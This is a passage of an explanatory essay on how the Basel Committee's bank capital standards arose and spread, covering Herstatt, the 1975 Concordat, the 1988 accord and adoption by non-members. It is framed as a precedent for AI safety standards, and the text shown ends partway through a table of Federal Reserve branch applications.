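# How Basel bank capital standards spread from a small group of states, and whether AI safety standards could do the same

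## What the Basel Committee is and why central banks created it

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum in which central banks and bank supervisors write common standards for banks, especially for how much shareholders' money banks must have at stake. It meets in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a meeting place. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich countries, set up the committee at the end of 1974. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, and virtually every country with internationally active banks introduced its first capital standard, including countries with no seat on the committee. These countries adopted the standard without a treaty requiring them to. A small number of states now host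 the developers of the most capable AI models, and the committee's history offers a precedent for how safety standards written by those states might spread to others.

### Bank capital and the fear of acting alone

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits and loans from other banks. The rest is capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Take a bank that holds loans worth 100 and has funded them with 94 of deposits and 6 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 4, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the bank can still repay its depositors in full. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the capital is gone and the depositors are 4 short. Supervisors measure the cushion as a ratio, which in its simplest form is:

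capital ratio = capital ÷ total assets

The bank in the example has a ratio of 6%. (Since 1988 the committee's standards have used a weighted total of assets in place of the plain one.)

In the decades before 1974, this cushion thinned in several countries. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, traced the plain ratio from 1940 to 1990 and found that the Swiss average halved between 1940 and 1970, while the American average declined through the 1960s and then fell quickly between 1971 and 1973. British banks seem to be an exception because their ratio jumped to 7.4% in 1969, but most of that increase came from banks disclosing reserves they had previously hidden.

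A government that wants safer banks can require them to hold more capital, but this also limits how much they can lend. With $8 of capital, a bank can hold $200 of loans under a 4% requirement but only $100 under an 8% requirement. The bank under the stricter requirement has to earn more on each loan to give its shareholders the same return, so borrowers with a choice will tend to go to the other bank. A state that tightens its rules alone therefore risks sending business to banks from laxer states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* quotes Daniel Tarullo of the US Federal Reserve, who names this competitive advantage as one of the two concerns behind the 1988 capital standard. The other was the danger that thinly capitalised international banks posed to the financial system.

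There was some evidence in the 1970s that banks did move. Peter Cooke, the Bank of England official who chaired the committee from 1977, described in the Bank's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* (1981) how new offshore centres had attracted banks by offering favourable tax and regulatory treatment. Because the centres offered both, his account cannot show how much of the movement was due to lighter regulation.

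A state also could not protect itself just by keeping its own banks sound. Banks borrow from one another and make payments for one another, and by the early 1970s much of this crossed borders. Cooke pointed especially to the euro-markets, where banks borrowed and lent currencies, chiefly dollars, outside the countries that issued them. Many banks had come to rely on foreign banks for ready cash. When a bank fails, its foreign creditors lose money, and other banks may withhold payments from each other because they cannot tell which others are affected. But supervision was still national. Cooke wrote of "a supervisory vacuum" in which neither the home nor the host country's authorities considered some foreign branches their responsibility, and he recalled that supervisors in the major countries had had little contact with each other.

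### The failure of Bankhaus Herstatt

The bank that exposed this, Bankhaus Herstatt of Cologne, was only the 35th largest in West Germany, according to Norman (2015), *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. It lost its money trading currencies. The dollar had floated since March 1973, and Schenk (2021), in *The Development of International Correspondent Banking in the USA 1970–89*, notes that hardly any trader under sixty could have had experience of floating exchange rates. Herstatt's seven traders recorded their deals on a small computer with a cancel key, which let them keep some deals off the daily printout and so exceed their limits unseen. In June 1974 losses of about DM470 million came to light. WordDisk's *Herstatt Bank*, an encyclopedia entry and a weaker source than the archival studies, gives the bank's capital as DM44 million. If that is right,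 the bank lost more than ten times its capital.

What turned a German loss into an international one was the time difference between Frankfurt and New York. A currency trade has two halves. A bank that sells Deutschmarks for dollars hands over the marks in Frankfurt during the German day and collects the dollars in New York some hours later. Schenk follows one such trade through the archives of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York:

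1. On 25 June the New York bank Morgan Guaranty agreed to exchange Deutschmarks for dollars with Herstatt.
2. On 26 June Morgan paid Herstatt DM33.2 million through the Frankfurt clearing. In return it expected $13 million that day from Chase Manhattan, the New York bank that made Herstatt's dollar payments.
3. At about 3pm in Germany, 10am in New York, the German authorities closed Herstatt.
4. Chase stopped Herstatt's dollar payments. Morgan had already given up its marks, and all it had in exchange was a claim on a closed bank.

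Morgan was one of many banks affected. Herstatt had asked Chase to pay out about $352 million that day and had told it to expect 13 banks to send funds to cover this, but only one payment, of $64 million, arrived. The American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011) puts the eventual losses at about $620 million, spread across banks from New York to Singapore.

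The larger damage came from banks that were afraid of being next. On 27 June many of them told their New York correspondents (the banks that pay and collect dollars for them) to pay nobody until the other side's money had definitely arrived. Each payment a bank held back left another bank short of funds for its own payments. By Monday 1 July, Schenk writes, almost no payments were moving. The New York Clearing House, the banks' joint payments organisation, then released all the waiting orders at once and let banks recall a payment until the next morning. This restarted the system, but daily clearings fell from about $60 billion before the collapse to about $36 billion.

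The right of recall spread the uncertainty abroad, because a European bank could not be sure until late in its next working day that it could keep the money it had received. After Chase recalled $16 million that it had paid out for an Italian bank, most of it on its way to a Swiss bank, the three main Swiss banks agreed to stop dealing with their New York correspondents. According to Norman, Schroders in London told the Bank of England in mid-July that raising six-month deposits now took half a day, when it had once taken five minutes. Schenk writes that the recall arrangement lapsed after a few days, but the telexes in Norman's account suggest that the disruption lasted longer. London bankers were still asking New York to drop the arrangement on 16 July, and Dutch bankers raised the matter on 23 July.

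### The governors set up a committee

In early July 1974, at a meeting at the BIS, Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described to other central bankers how the clearing had frozen. Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year as Herstatt. The oil price had meanwhile quadrupled, and it was unclear whether banks could safely lend the oil producers' new surpluses to the countries that had to borrow to pay for oil.

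In September the governors issued a statement meant to calm the markets. Cooke reports in the Bank of England paper that they declined to set detailed rules in advance for supporting banks that ran short of cash, but said that the means existed and would be used if necessary. They also concluded that national authorities had to coordinate their supervision of international banking better. Cooke and Amrein both date the decision to create a standing committee to that September. Goodhart (2011) quotes a formal mandate from the governors' December meeting in *External and foreign exchange issues*, a chapter of his history of the committee from 1974 to 1997. That would explain why the BIS dates the founding to the end of 1974. The new body, called the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, first met in February 1975 under George Blunden of the Bank of England.

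The Committee's members came from twelve countries: Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Luxembourg belong to the G10, which despite its name has eleven members. Cooke's paper lists Luxembourg together with Belgium.

Each country sent two experts, one from bank supervision and one from the foreign exchange side. No foreign ministry took part, largely because of the work itself. The September statement was a promise about lending to banks in difficulty, which central banks can do and diplomats cannot. In Britain the central bank was also the supervisor, though Amrein notes that it had no legal mandate for that role until 1979. The members needed to talk in confidence about weak banks, sometimes by name, and Cooke thought the personal contacts formed at the meetings were perhaps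 their most important result. Goodhart, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote of "a conscious aim to instill a 'club'-like atmosphere" in which members could reach compromises. A negotiation between governments would probably have meant a treaty that parliaments had to ratify, whereas the governors could create a committee of their own officials on their own authority.

The committee's first assignment from the governors was to give particular attention to an early warning system for banking trouble. Goodhart records that the subject was on the agenda at all five meetings in 1975, and that the members soon found they were unwilling to build one. They were unwilling, according to Cooke, because national systems and laws differed too much, an international monitor would duplicate national work, and the supervisor closest to a problem should deal with it. According to The Conversation's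 *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, only an informal sharing of gossip survived. Even with a crisis fresh in their minds, the members would not let a common body monitor their banks.

They also didn't fix the payment problem that had made Herstatt's failure so disruptive. Schenk found from the early minutes that they paid little attention to payments. A bank that pays its side of a currency trade before collecting the other side still runs what bankers call Herstatt risk. According to Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*, a BIS study found that only about a third of currency transactions fully eliminate this risk by making each payment conditional on the other.

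### The 1975 Concordat

The members could agree more easily on who should supervise what. According to Goodhart, this had not been the governors' main worry in 1974. It was the subject of the Groupe de Contact, a less formal club of supervisors from the European Economic Community that had met since 1972 and shared some members with the committee. The result was the Basel Committee's *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), soon known as the Concordat. The governors endorsed it that December.

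The Concordat divides supervision between the home supervisor (called the parent authority in the early documents), in the country where a bank has its headquarters, and the host supervisor, in a foreign country where the bank operates. The division depends on whether the foreign office is a branch, which is part of the bank itself, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company that the bank owns. It also depends on whether the supervisors are checking solvency or liquidity. A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it has the cash to pay what falls due today.

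| | Liquidity | Solvency |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign branch | Host | Home |
| Foreign subsidiary | Host | Host first, with the home supervisor taking account of the parent bank's exposure |

The host country's supervisor is better placed to watch a foreign office's cash, because the office has to manage it by local customs and regulations. A branch is part of the bank and only as solvent as the whole, which the home supervisor can see. The host has the legal duty to supervise subsidiaries, but the home supervisor also has an interest in them because a parent bank may feel morally bound to rescue a company that carries its name.

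Beyond this division, the Concordat set a more general principle that no foreign establishment should escape supervision and that both home and host should judge the supervision adequate. By 1986, according to a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO's *International Coordination of Bank Supervision* (1986), this meant that a country had to satisfy itself about a foreign bank's home supervision before the bank did business there. The Concordat also asked supervisors to share information and to let each other inspect banks on their territory. It did not settle who would lend to a foreign bank in a crisis, and Cooke stressed that it was never meant to.

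He acknowledged that, six years on, supervisors had not fully put the guidelines into practice, "and certainly not in law", and that bank secrecy rules still hindered information sharing. In 1983 the Basel Committee replaced the guidelines with its *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, which added that supervisors must be able to examine a bank's worldwide business as a whole. Otherwise, a bank could build up risks in a subsidiary somewhere with looser rules.

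The Concordat could not work among twelve countries alone, because banks had offices in many more. The committee circulated papers to outside supervisors from the start. In July 1979 the Bank of England brought supervisors from about eighty countries to London for their first worldwide meeting. They made no formal decisions, but Cooke reports that they generally accepted the Concordat's principles, four years after a much smaller group had settled the text.

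### A committee without legal power

The committee has never had the power to order anyone to do anything. According to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking*, it is not an international organisation and has no legal personality, its charter is not a treaty, and agreements among its members are not formally a source of law. The committee's *Charter* disclaims any "formal supranational authority" and provides for decisions by consensus. In practice, a single determined member can hold up a standard, so every standard that passes must be acceptable to all members.

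The committee first publishes a draft standard and normally allows 90 days for comments. Once the members agree, major decisions go to the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the committee, for endorsement. Each jurisdiction then uses its own procedure to write the standard into its rules, and only those national rules bind a bank. The standard is a minimum, so national rules may be stricter.

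The members' commitments to one another have become firmer over time. In 1981 Cooke wrote that the committee did not specifically aim to harmonise national arrangements, though he hoped for some convergence as supervisors learned from each other. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) describes the Concordat as recommended guidelines that members undertook to work towards "according to the means available to them". Under the present charter, members commit to implementing the standards by a set date and having their implementation reviewed, though the commitment is still political and no court can enforce it.

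### The three capital standards

In its first years the committee set no minimum for capital. That changed after the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, when its members saw the capital ratios of the main international banks falling as the risks grew. Since 1988 the committee has issued three generations of capital standards. They use the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a percentage meant to reflect its risk.

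| Date | Standard | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | Basel I | Minimum capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets, with a deadline at the end of 1992 |
| January 1996 | Amendment to Basel I | Capital for market risks such as currency and share price movements; first use of internal models |
| June 2004 | Basel II | Wider use of internal models, plus supervisory review and public disclosure |
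| December 2010 | Basel III | More and better capital, a minimum ratio to unweighted assets, and liquidity requirements, with most of the phasing-in between 2013 and 2019 |
| 2017 | Final Basel III revisions | A limit on how far internal models can lower a bank's requirement |

Internal models are a bank's own risk estimates, which it may use to set its capital requirement if its supervisor permits. The committee developed Basel III in response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which banks had entered with too much debt and too little cash. The BIS history acknowledges that, at the height of the crisis, many people stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. The committee's own analyses then showed that banks varied to a worrying degree in how they calculated their risk-weighted assets, and the 2017 revisions were largely an attempt to reduce that variation.

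## How an American–British agreement became the 1988 capital standard

Within a year of their first meeting, the members of the Basel Committee agreed on who should supervise a bank's foreign offices. They took until 1988 to agree on how much capital an international bank should hold, and did so only after two members, the United States and Britain, had made a deal without the others.

### Latin American debt and the American banks

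The pressure for a common standard began with loans to Latin America. Oatley reports in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not service their loans. Losing a little over 70% of that money would have used up the nine banks' combined capital.

The American government responded through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. The IMF lent the debtor governments money so that they could keep paying the banks, and the banks rescheduled their old loans and made new ones. The IMF needed 47% more resources for this, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded that the banks be regulated more tightly and hold more capital. The banks objected that stricter American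 rules would help their foreign competitors, especially the Japanese.

Japanese banks accounted for more than a third of international lending in the mid-1980s, according to Tamura's *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005). They held little capital by American standards, which let them lend more cheaply. Japanese bankers denied that this made the banks weak. The banks owned large blocks of shares in other companies, recorded in their accounts at the original purchase price. The shares were now worth far more, and the bankers regarded the difference as a cushion against bad loans. Whether the banks had too little capital therefore depended partly on whether these gains were counted.

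American supervisors first tried to act alone. In January 1986 the three federal agencies that supervise banks proposed to measure capital against risk-weighted assets. They worried about the rapid growth of off-balance-sheet guarantees and other commitments, and they saw that other large countries already weighted assets by risk. American banks protested that the plan would put them at a disadvantage to foreign banks and to American nonbank financial firms. The agencies concluded that the reform was not politically feasible unless other countries did something similar.

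Basel was the obvious place to arrange this, since the committee there had been working on capital for some years. Its members largely agreed that assets should carry different weights, but they could not agree on what counted as capital. According to Tamura, the Americans grew frustrated with the other members' reluctance to commit. Citing the political scientist Ethan Kapstein, he writes that they could keep negotiating in Basel, adopt a new standard at home regardless, or agree one with a country that already had a similar system and then extend it to others. They chose the third option and approached the Bank of England.

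### The agreement of January 1987

The Bank of England had its own reasons to accept. London was in the middle of the "Big Bang", the 1986 overhaul of its financial markets, and the Bank wanted a way to deal with off-balance-sheet commitments. The European Community was preparing a capital standard that the Bank disliked, and a joint position with Washington would help counter it. Banks in the City of London also felt competition from Japan.

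Talks began in the autumn of 1986 between Brian Quinn of the Bank of England and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve. The two sides weighted assets in similar ways but defined capital differently. Only the Americans counted certain convertible bonds, and only the British counted some perpetual preferred shares. Quinn and Taylor resolved this by dividing capital in two. Shareholders' equity and retained profits would count without limit, while disputed instruments would count only up to a ceiling. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) set the ceiling at half of the unlimited capital left after subtracting intangible assets. A bank with $100 million of unlimited capital and $10 million of intangibles could add up to $45 million of disputed instruments.

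The two countries announced the agreement on 8 January 1987. It would have applied a common minimum ratio to all banks in both countries, though the negotiators had not yet set the figure. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. A joint release by the US Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve (1987) also presented the agreement as a step towards international minimum standards.

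Nobody seems to have known how other countries would join. In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard's *International Banking Supervision*, the British minister Ian Stewart said that the two countries were discussing their proposals with supervisors in Europe and Japan, but that it was too early to say what would happen next. Meanwhile, the two central banks kept drafting. According to the news report *U.S., Britain Agree Further Bank Capital Proposals*, they agreed on how to measure the risk in swaps, forward contracts and options before the deadline for comments on the January text.

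### What New York and London could withhold

The Americans had approached Japanese officials before the announcement. Tamura recounts that Gerald Corrigan, who headed the New York Fed, contacted Toyoo Gyoten of the Japanese Ministry of Finance in November 1986 and invited him to send officials for talks. Three came in early December. Over dinner, Corrigan told them that an American–British agreement was coming and asked whether Japan might be interested in joining. He gave them few details, and they went home without making a commitment.

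Japanese bankers complained loudly when they saw the proposal. They thought its hidden purpose was to stop their growth by taking away their cheaper funding. Mitsui Bank, whose president chaired the Japanese bankers' federation, wrote to the authorities in all three countries. It argued that unrealised gains on shares had worked well as a buffer, that mortgages or other property secured most Japanese loans, and that Japanese supervisors continuously monitored the quality of banks' assets. Tamura finds these arguments unconvincing because the same banks were not complying with Japan's own capital rules.

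But the bankers did not think they could refuse. New York is where banks settle dollar payments, and London was the centre of the euro-markets. Japanese banks had no natural supply of dollar deposits, so they depended on these markets to fund their dollar lending. According to Tamura, the banks saw the proposal as a real threat to shut them out of both cities, which would have been disastrous for their international business.

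The threat was implicit in host supervisors' ordinary power to decide whether a foreign bank may open an office or buy a local bank, and neither the American nor the British announcement stated it. The Concordat already encouraged hosts to ask whether a bank's home supervision was adequate, and a common minimum would have given two of the most important hosts a ready test. Carrying out the threat would have hurt New York and London, because banks that did a third of the world's international lending also brought business there. The two governments never had to show whether they would go that far.

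The United States and Britain could also have gone ahead without the others. If a country had stayed out, its banks in New York and London would still have operated under the American–British definition of capital, but it would have had no part in writing that definition. This probably mattered to the European members as well as to Japan.

### From the January proposal to the accord

By December 1987 the negotiation was back in the Basel Committee. On 10 December the American agencies published a framework that the Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987) attributes to "12 leading industrial countries". This was the committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987). The members had left open at least one large question, which was how to allow for the risk that a foreign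 government would be unable to obtain the foreign currency it owed. The committee asked for views on two options. The first would have favoured only a bank's own country and treated all foreign countries alike. The second would have favoured a defined group of creditworthy countries. Banks in the member countries overwhelmingly preferred the second. They argued that the risk varied greatly between countries, and that banks needed to hold the bonds of major foreign governments as a ready reserve. The European Community's members also objected to the first option because they were committed to treating claims on one another's governments and banks as they treated claims on their own.

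The committee accepted the group. It also amended other parts of the draft but, by its own account, rejected comments that would have weakened the definition of capital or upset the competitive balance between countries. The governors endorsed the result in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported on the 12th in *Central bankers from the Group of 10* (1988). The Basel Committee's *International convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1988) gives 15 July as the publication date.

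### The 8% rule

The standard in the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) is:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

At least half of the capital had to be core capital (tier 1), meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest, supplementary capital (tier 2), could include general reserves against future losses, some instruments that mix features of debt and shares, and a limited amount of long-term debt that a bank repays only after paying its other creditors. Banks had to reach 7.25% by the end of 1990 and 8% by the end of 1992.

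The accord had five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. The lowest weights went mainly to claims on governments and banks in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich countries. The committee also included countries that had special lending arrangements with the IMF. A long-term loan to a bank outside this group had a weight of 100%, compared with 20% for the same loan to a bank inside it.

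Take a bank that holds 100 of each of four kinds of asset:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Claims on OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Company loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 |

The bank needs capital of 13.6, which is 8% of 170, and at least 6.8 of this must be core capital. The requirement is only 3.4% of its total assets of 400. If all its assets were company loans, it would need 32.

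The committee preferred this method to the plain ratio because it gives banks no reason to avoid safe assets. A bank that keeps government bonds for emergencies does not have to hold extra capital against them. The method also covers business that a balance sheet leaves out. If a bank guarantees a company's debt of 100, it must hold the same capital as if it had lent the 100.

The weights are crude. Oatley points out that a loan to a company with the top credit rating requires as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, although the start-up pays more interest. A bank can therefore earn more by choosing riskier borrowers within each category. The committee acknowledged that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and that the standard dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would not repay. Supervisors still had to judge other risks for themselves, including changes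 in interest rates.

### What Japan and the other members obtained

The January 1987 proposal would have applied the common minimum to primary capital, which did not include unrealised gains on long-term investments. The two central banks promised only to take some account of these gains afterwards. The 1988 accord lets a bank include them in tier 2 after a 55% discount, which allows for falling share prices and the tax due on a sale. The committee said this was relevant to banks that had traditionally held very large amounts of shares at their original cost, a description that fits the Japanese banks well. The accord partly met their main demand, which had been to have these gains counted.

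Suppose a bank bought shares for 20 and they are now worth 120. The gain is 100, of which 45 counts as capital, provided that tier 2 as a whole does not exceed tier 1. With this concession, the bank in the table, which needs 13.6 of capital, could meet the standard without raising any money if it had 6.8 of core capital and about 15 of unrealised gains. But the amount that counts depends on share prices. If the shares fall by half to 60, the gain shrinks to 40 and only 18 counts.

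The accord made concessions to other countries besides Japan. The instruments it accepts as tier 2 include long-term preferred shares from Canada, *titres participatifs* from France, *Genussscheine* from Germany, perpetual debt from Britain and mandatory convertible debt from the United States. Each national supervisor could decide which tier 2 elements to allow. One member, which the committee did not name, objected to the whole arrangement and wanted to count only core capital.

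The risk weights changed too. In January 1987 the United States and Britain had proposed a weight of 25% for long-term bonds of a bank's own government and 25% for short-term claims on other banks. They had no special category for home mortgages, which left these at 100%. If the bonds in the table are long-term bonds of the bank's own government and the claims on banks are short-term, the January weights give risk-weighted assets of 250, compared with 170 under the accord. The twelve countries therefore rewrote a good deal of what the two had drafted. The lower total doesn't prove that the final standard was easier overall, because the January proposal had no figure for the minimum ratio.

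### Why the members agreed

Political scientists disagree about what drove this bargain. Kapstein, whose main account is *Governing the Global Economy* (1994), starts from the dilemma of a supervisor who wants safer banks but fears acting alone. Cynthia Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals For International Convergence* describes the same conflict. The industrialised countries all wanted sound international banks, but each also wanted its own banks to earn more than the others'. On this view, the accord was a shared solution, because countries that raised their requirements together could each have safer banks without losing business.

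Oatley objects that there was no common problem of this kind. He argues that a government that insures its own banks' depositors already has a reason to make those banks safe, and that governments need only agree which of them is responsible for which bank. Tamura disagrees, arguing that in closely connected markets one country's bank failure harms the others, and that no country can deal with this by regulating only its own banks. Herstatt's collapse cost banks from New York to Singapore money, which supports Tamura's point about harm. It is weaker support for the 1988 rule, because Herstatt lost its money on currency trading, a risk that the accord left to national supervisors.

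Kapstein's account also doesn't fully fit the timing. The debt crisis had exposed the danger of thin capital years before 1987, and the same twelve countries were already discussing it in Basel. Their growing agreement about risk weights helps to explain why they could finish the text within eighteen months of the American–British announcement, but not why they hadn't finished it earlier. The change was that two members had shown they would go ahead without the others.

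Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians wanted to make their banks safer without making them bear the whole cost, and so sought to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Until January 1987, Japan could keep its own rules and its banks could still do business in New York and London. In their account, the United States used its market power to take that option away. Japan then had to choose between the accord and being shut out of those markets, which was worse. A country in that position may sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than before.

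There is good evidence for the pressure. The British and American authorities singled out Japan, and American bankers were open about what they wanted. Tamura quotes Ira Stepanian, president of the Bank of Boston, complaining that the January agreement left out a country with seven of the world's ten top banks. The evidence that the accord moved income to American banks is much weaker. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), a study of share prices, found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63% from the accord, while those of other banks saw no significant effect. It concluded that Japanese banks had kept their pricing advantage. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because share prices reflect investors' expectations and Japan was in the middle of a stock market boom, but it suggests the opposite of a transfer of wealth out of Japan. Oatley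 and Nabors may be right about what the Americans intended, but this evidence doesn't support the claim that it worked.

They may also underrate the Japanese officials. Tamura argues that the Ministry of Finance wanted stronger capital rules for its own reasons, but the banks had enough political influence to resist them. An international agreement gave the ministry outside pressure (*gaiatsu*) that it could use at home. If so, the accord was less of a defeat for the ministry than for the bankers, though even the bankers got part of what they had asked for. But Tamura also finds that Japan's application of the standard fell short of its spirit throughout the 1990s, so the ministry's success at home was limited too.

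David Singer's *Regulating Capital* (2007) explains more clearly why the United States moved first. In his account, a supervisor has to satisfy both legislators, whose voters will be angry if banks fail, and banks, which will complain to the same legislators if regulation loses them business. In quiet times there is usually a level of capital that both will tolerate. A banking crisis raises the minimum that legislators will accept, while competition from less regulated foreign banks lowers the maximum that domestic banks will accept. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, the supervisor looks for an international standard, because it allows a higher requirement at home with less loss of business.

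American supervisors were in this position. Congress wanted more capital after the debt crisis, the banks pointed to Japan, and the banks opposed the agencies' attempt to act alone in 1986. Singer's theory also fits Japan's late entry, since Japanese banks were gaining business and their supervisors had no comparable crisis to answer for. It is less useful for explaining why Japan then agreed, which depended on the importance of New York and London and probably on the ministry's wish to discipline its own banks. The American motive and means were both necessary, but neither explains the concessions in the final text, which look more like Kapstein's account of supervisors working out terms they could all accept.

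In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argues that whether an international standard takes hold depends on agreement among the great powers, which he defines by the size of their internal markets. If they agree, their markets all operate under one standard, and other countries find it expensive to stay outside. If they disagree, each may promote its own standard, or they may sign a common text that nobody enforces. An international committee is useful to the great powers, but it cannot replace their agreement.

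The sequence from 1986 to 1988 mostly fits this. The Basel Committee had the same members and no legal power both before and after the American–British deal, yet it produced a capital standard only once the United States, Britain and Japan were willing to accept one. Britain is an awkward case because its influence came less from the size of its economy than from the foreign banks that did business in London. Those banks could in principle have moved elsewhere, which domestic customers cannot easily do. By acting with New York, the Bank of England made it much harder for those banks to find an equally good alternative to London.

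The members sent the accord to supervisors worldwide and encouraged countries outside the G10 to apply it to banks with significant international business. These countries had taken no part in the bargaining over share gains, mortgages or preferred shares, and the committee had no power to make them adopt the accord.

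## How markets gave non-members reasons to adopt

Governments outside the Basel Committee had made no commitment to follow the 1988 accord, but their banks often wanted things from the countries that had written it: branches in New York and London, loans from the large international banks, and foreign buyers for their shares and bonds. By early 1994, according to GAO's *International Banking* (1994), virtually every non-member country with large international banks had introduced the accord or was working to do so.

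Foreign supervisors and foreign investors could both put pressure on these countries. A supervisor in a financial centre can refuse to let a foreign bank open there. Investors, rating agencies and other banks cannot do this, but they can make borrowing more expensive or decline to deal with the bank. They also tend to know less than a supervisor, who can demand documents before deciding. An investor may know little more than that a country has announced new rules.

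### Permission to open abroad

A bank entering a foreign country will often prefer a branch to a subsidiary, because a branch can lend against the whole bank's capital, while a subsidiary needs separate capital under the host country's rules. For example, to hold 500 of company loans in a New York subsidiary under an 8% requirement, a bank must place 40 of capital there, which it cannot easily use to cover losses elsewhere. Many countries also limit a loan to any one borrower to a share of the lender's capital, so a small subsidiary cannot serve large companies.

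US figures reflect this preference. GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996) reports that foreign banks had $974 billion of assets in the United States at the end of 1995. Branches and agencies (similar offices that generally cannot take deposits) held $761 billion of those assets, and subsidiaries held $208 billion.

The host supervisor sees only a foreign bank's local branch, so it depends on the home supervisor to notice losses elsewhere. The Basel Committee therefore advised hosts, in its 1983 revision of the Concordat, to discourage, restrict or forbid the operations of any foreign bank whose home supervision they considered inadequate. The failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed that supervisors had not consistently acted on this advice.

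BCCI had branches in over 70 countries and did much of its business in Britain. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. This made the Luxembourg authority the home supervisor, but it later told a British parliamentary committee that 98% of the group's activities fell outside its jurisdiction. In 1985 it told the other supervisors that it could not supervise the group, and suggested that BCCI incorporate separately in Britain so that the Bank of England could take the lead.

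No supervisor was prepared to take the lead in overseeing BCCI. In 1987 several supervisors set up an informal "College of Regulators" to share what they knew about the bank. GAO judged that the College was no substitute for a supervisor who could see the whole group. In July 1991 regulators around the world seized BCCI. Investigators said it had kept fraudulent accounts and used its complicated structure to evade supervision.

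By 1976, New York's banking regulators had turned BCCI away because it had no suitable main supervisor. In July 1991, the Federal Reserve charged that the bank had entered the country anyway, through secret arrangements to acquire American banks.

### The American law and the 1992 standards

Until then, a foreign bank with a licence from an American state needed no federal approval to open a branch. In December 1991 Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which gave the Federal Reserve a veto. To open a branch, a foreign bank has to meet two conditions:

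1. Its home supervisor must exercise comprehensive supervision on a consolidated basis, which means watching the bank's worldwide business as a whole.
2. The bank must give the Federal Reserve the information it needs to assess the application.

The Federal Reserve also considers whether the home supervisor has consented, whether the bank has the money and management to operate internationally, and whether it has promised enough access to its records. The Act also lets the Federal Reserve close a state-licensed office, and it soon used this power to end the American operations of Daiwa, a Japanese bank that had hidden large bond-trading losses in New York. Daiwa was punished for hiding losses rather than for having too little capital, and Japan was a member of the Basel Committee. But the case showed that the American authorities would shut out a major bank, which Japanese bankers could only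 guess at in 1987.

The Basel Committee was meanwhile writing its own response to BCCI. In March 1992, according to IELR's *Bank for International Settlements Considers Sanctions Against Central Banks* (1992), it was considering a ban on branches in the main industrial countries for any bank whose home country did not enforce the new standards. The text it published that July was less absolute. It asked host supervisors to check that a foreign bank's home supervisor was capable of consolidated supervision and had agreed to the expansion, and that each supervisor could collect information from its own banks' offices in the other's territory. If these conditions were not met and the home supervisor was not working to meet them, the host was supposed to keep the bank out, though it could instead admit the bank with restrictions if it supervised the local offices itself.

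Because of this second option, GAO considered the committee's test less strict than the American one. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards were no significant improvement and left gaps through which banks could still avoid regulation. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, expected the real pressure to fall on small jurisdictions that did not meet them. These judgements are compatible, because standards that a determined fraudster can evade may still put pressure on a small country whose honest banks want to open in London.

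The Act and the 1992 standards dealt with who supervised a bank and how well, and neither made adoption of the capital accord a condition of entry. But the committee told supervisors to give weight to the strength of a bank's capital when they considered an application, and the Federal Reserve applied a capital standard to banks that wanted branches. Since the members now shared one way of measuring capital, a bank from a country that used another method would have had to persuade a foreign official that its figures were comparable. It was probably easier to adopt the method the official already used.

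Hosts outside the committee could also adopt the test. Hong Kong, which had no seat in the 1990s, drew up *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, a checklist based on the 1992 standards. The criteria included whether the home supervisor had the legal power to supervise a bank's global business and to stop it from opening in particular places. A bank that avoided New York and London might therefore face similar questions in an Asian financial centre.

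By 29 January 1996, the Federal Reserve had received 96 applications under the Act:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 45 |
| Withdrawn by the bank | 17 |
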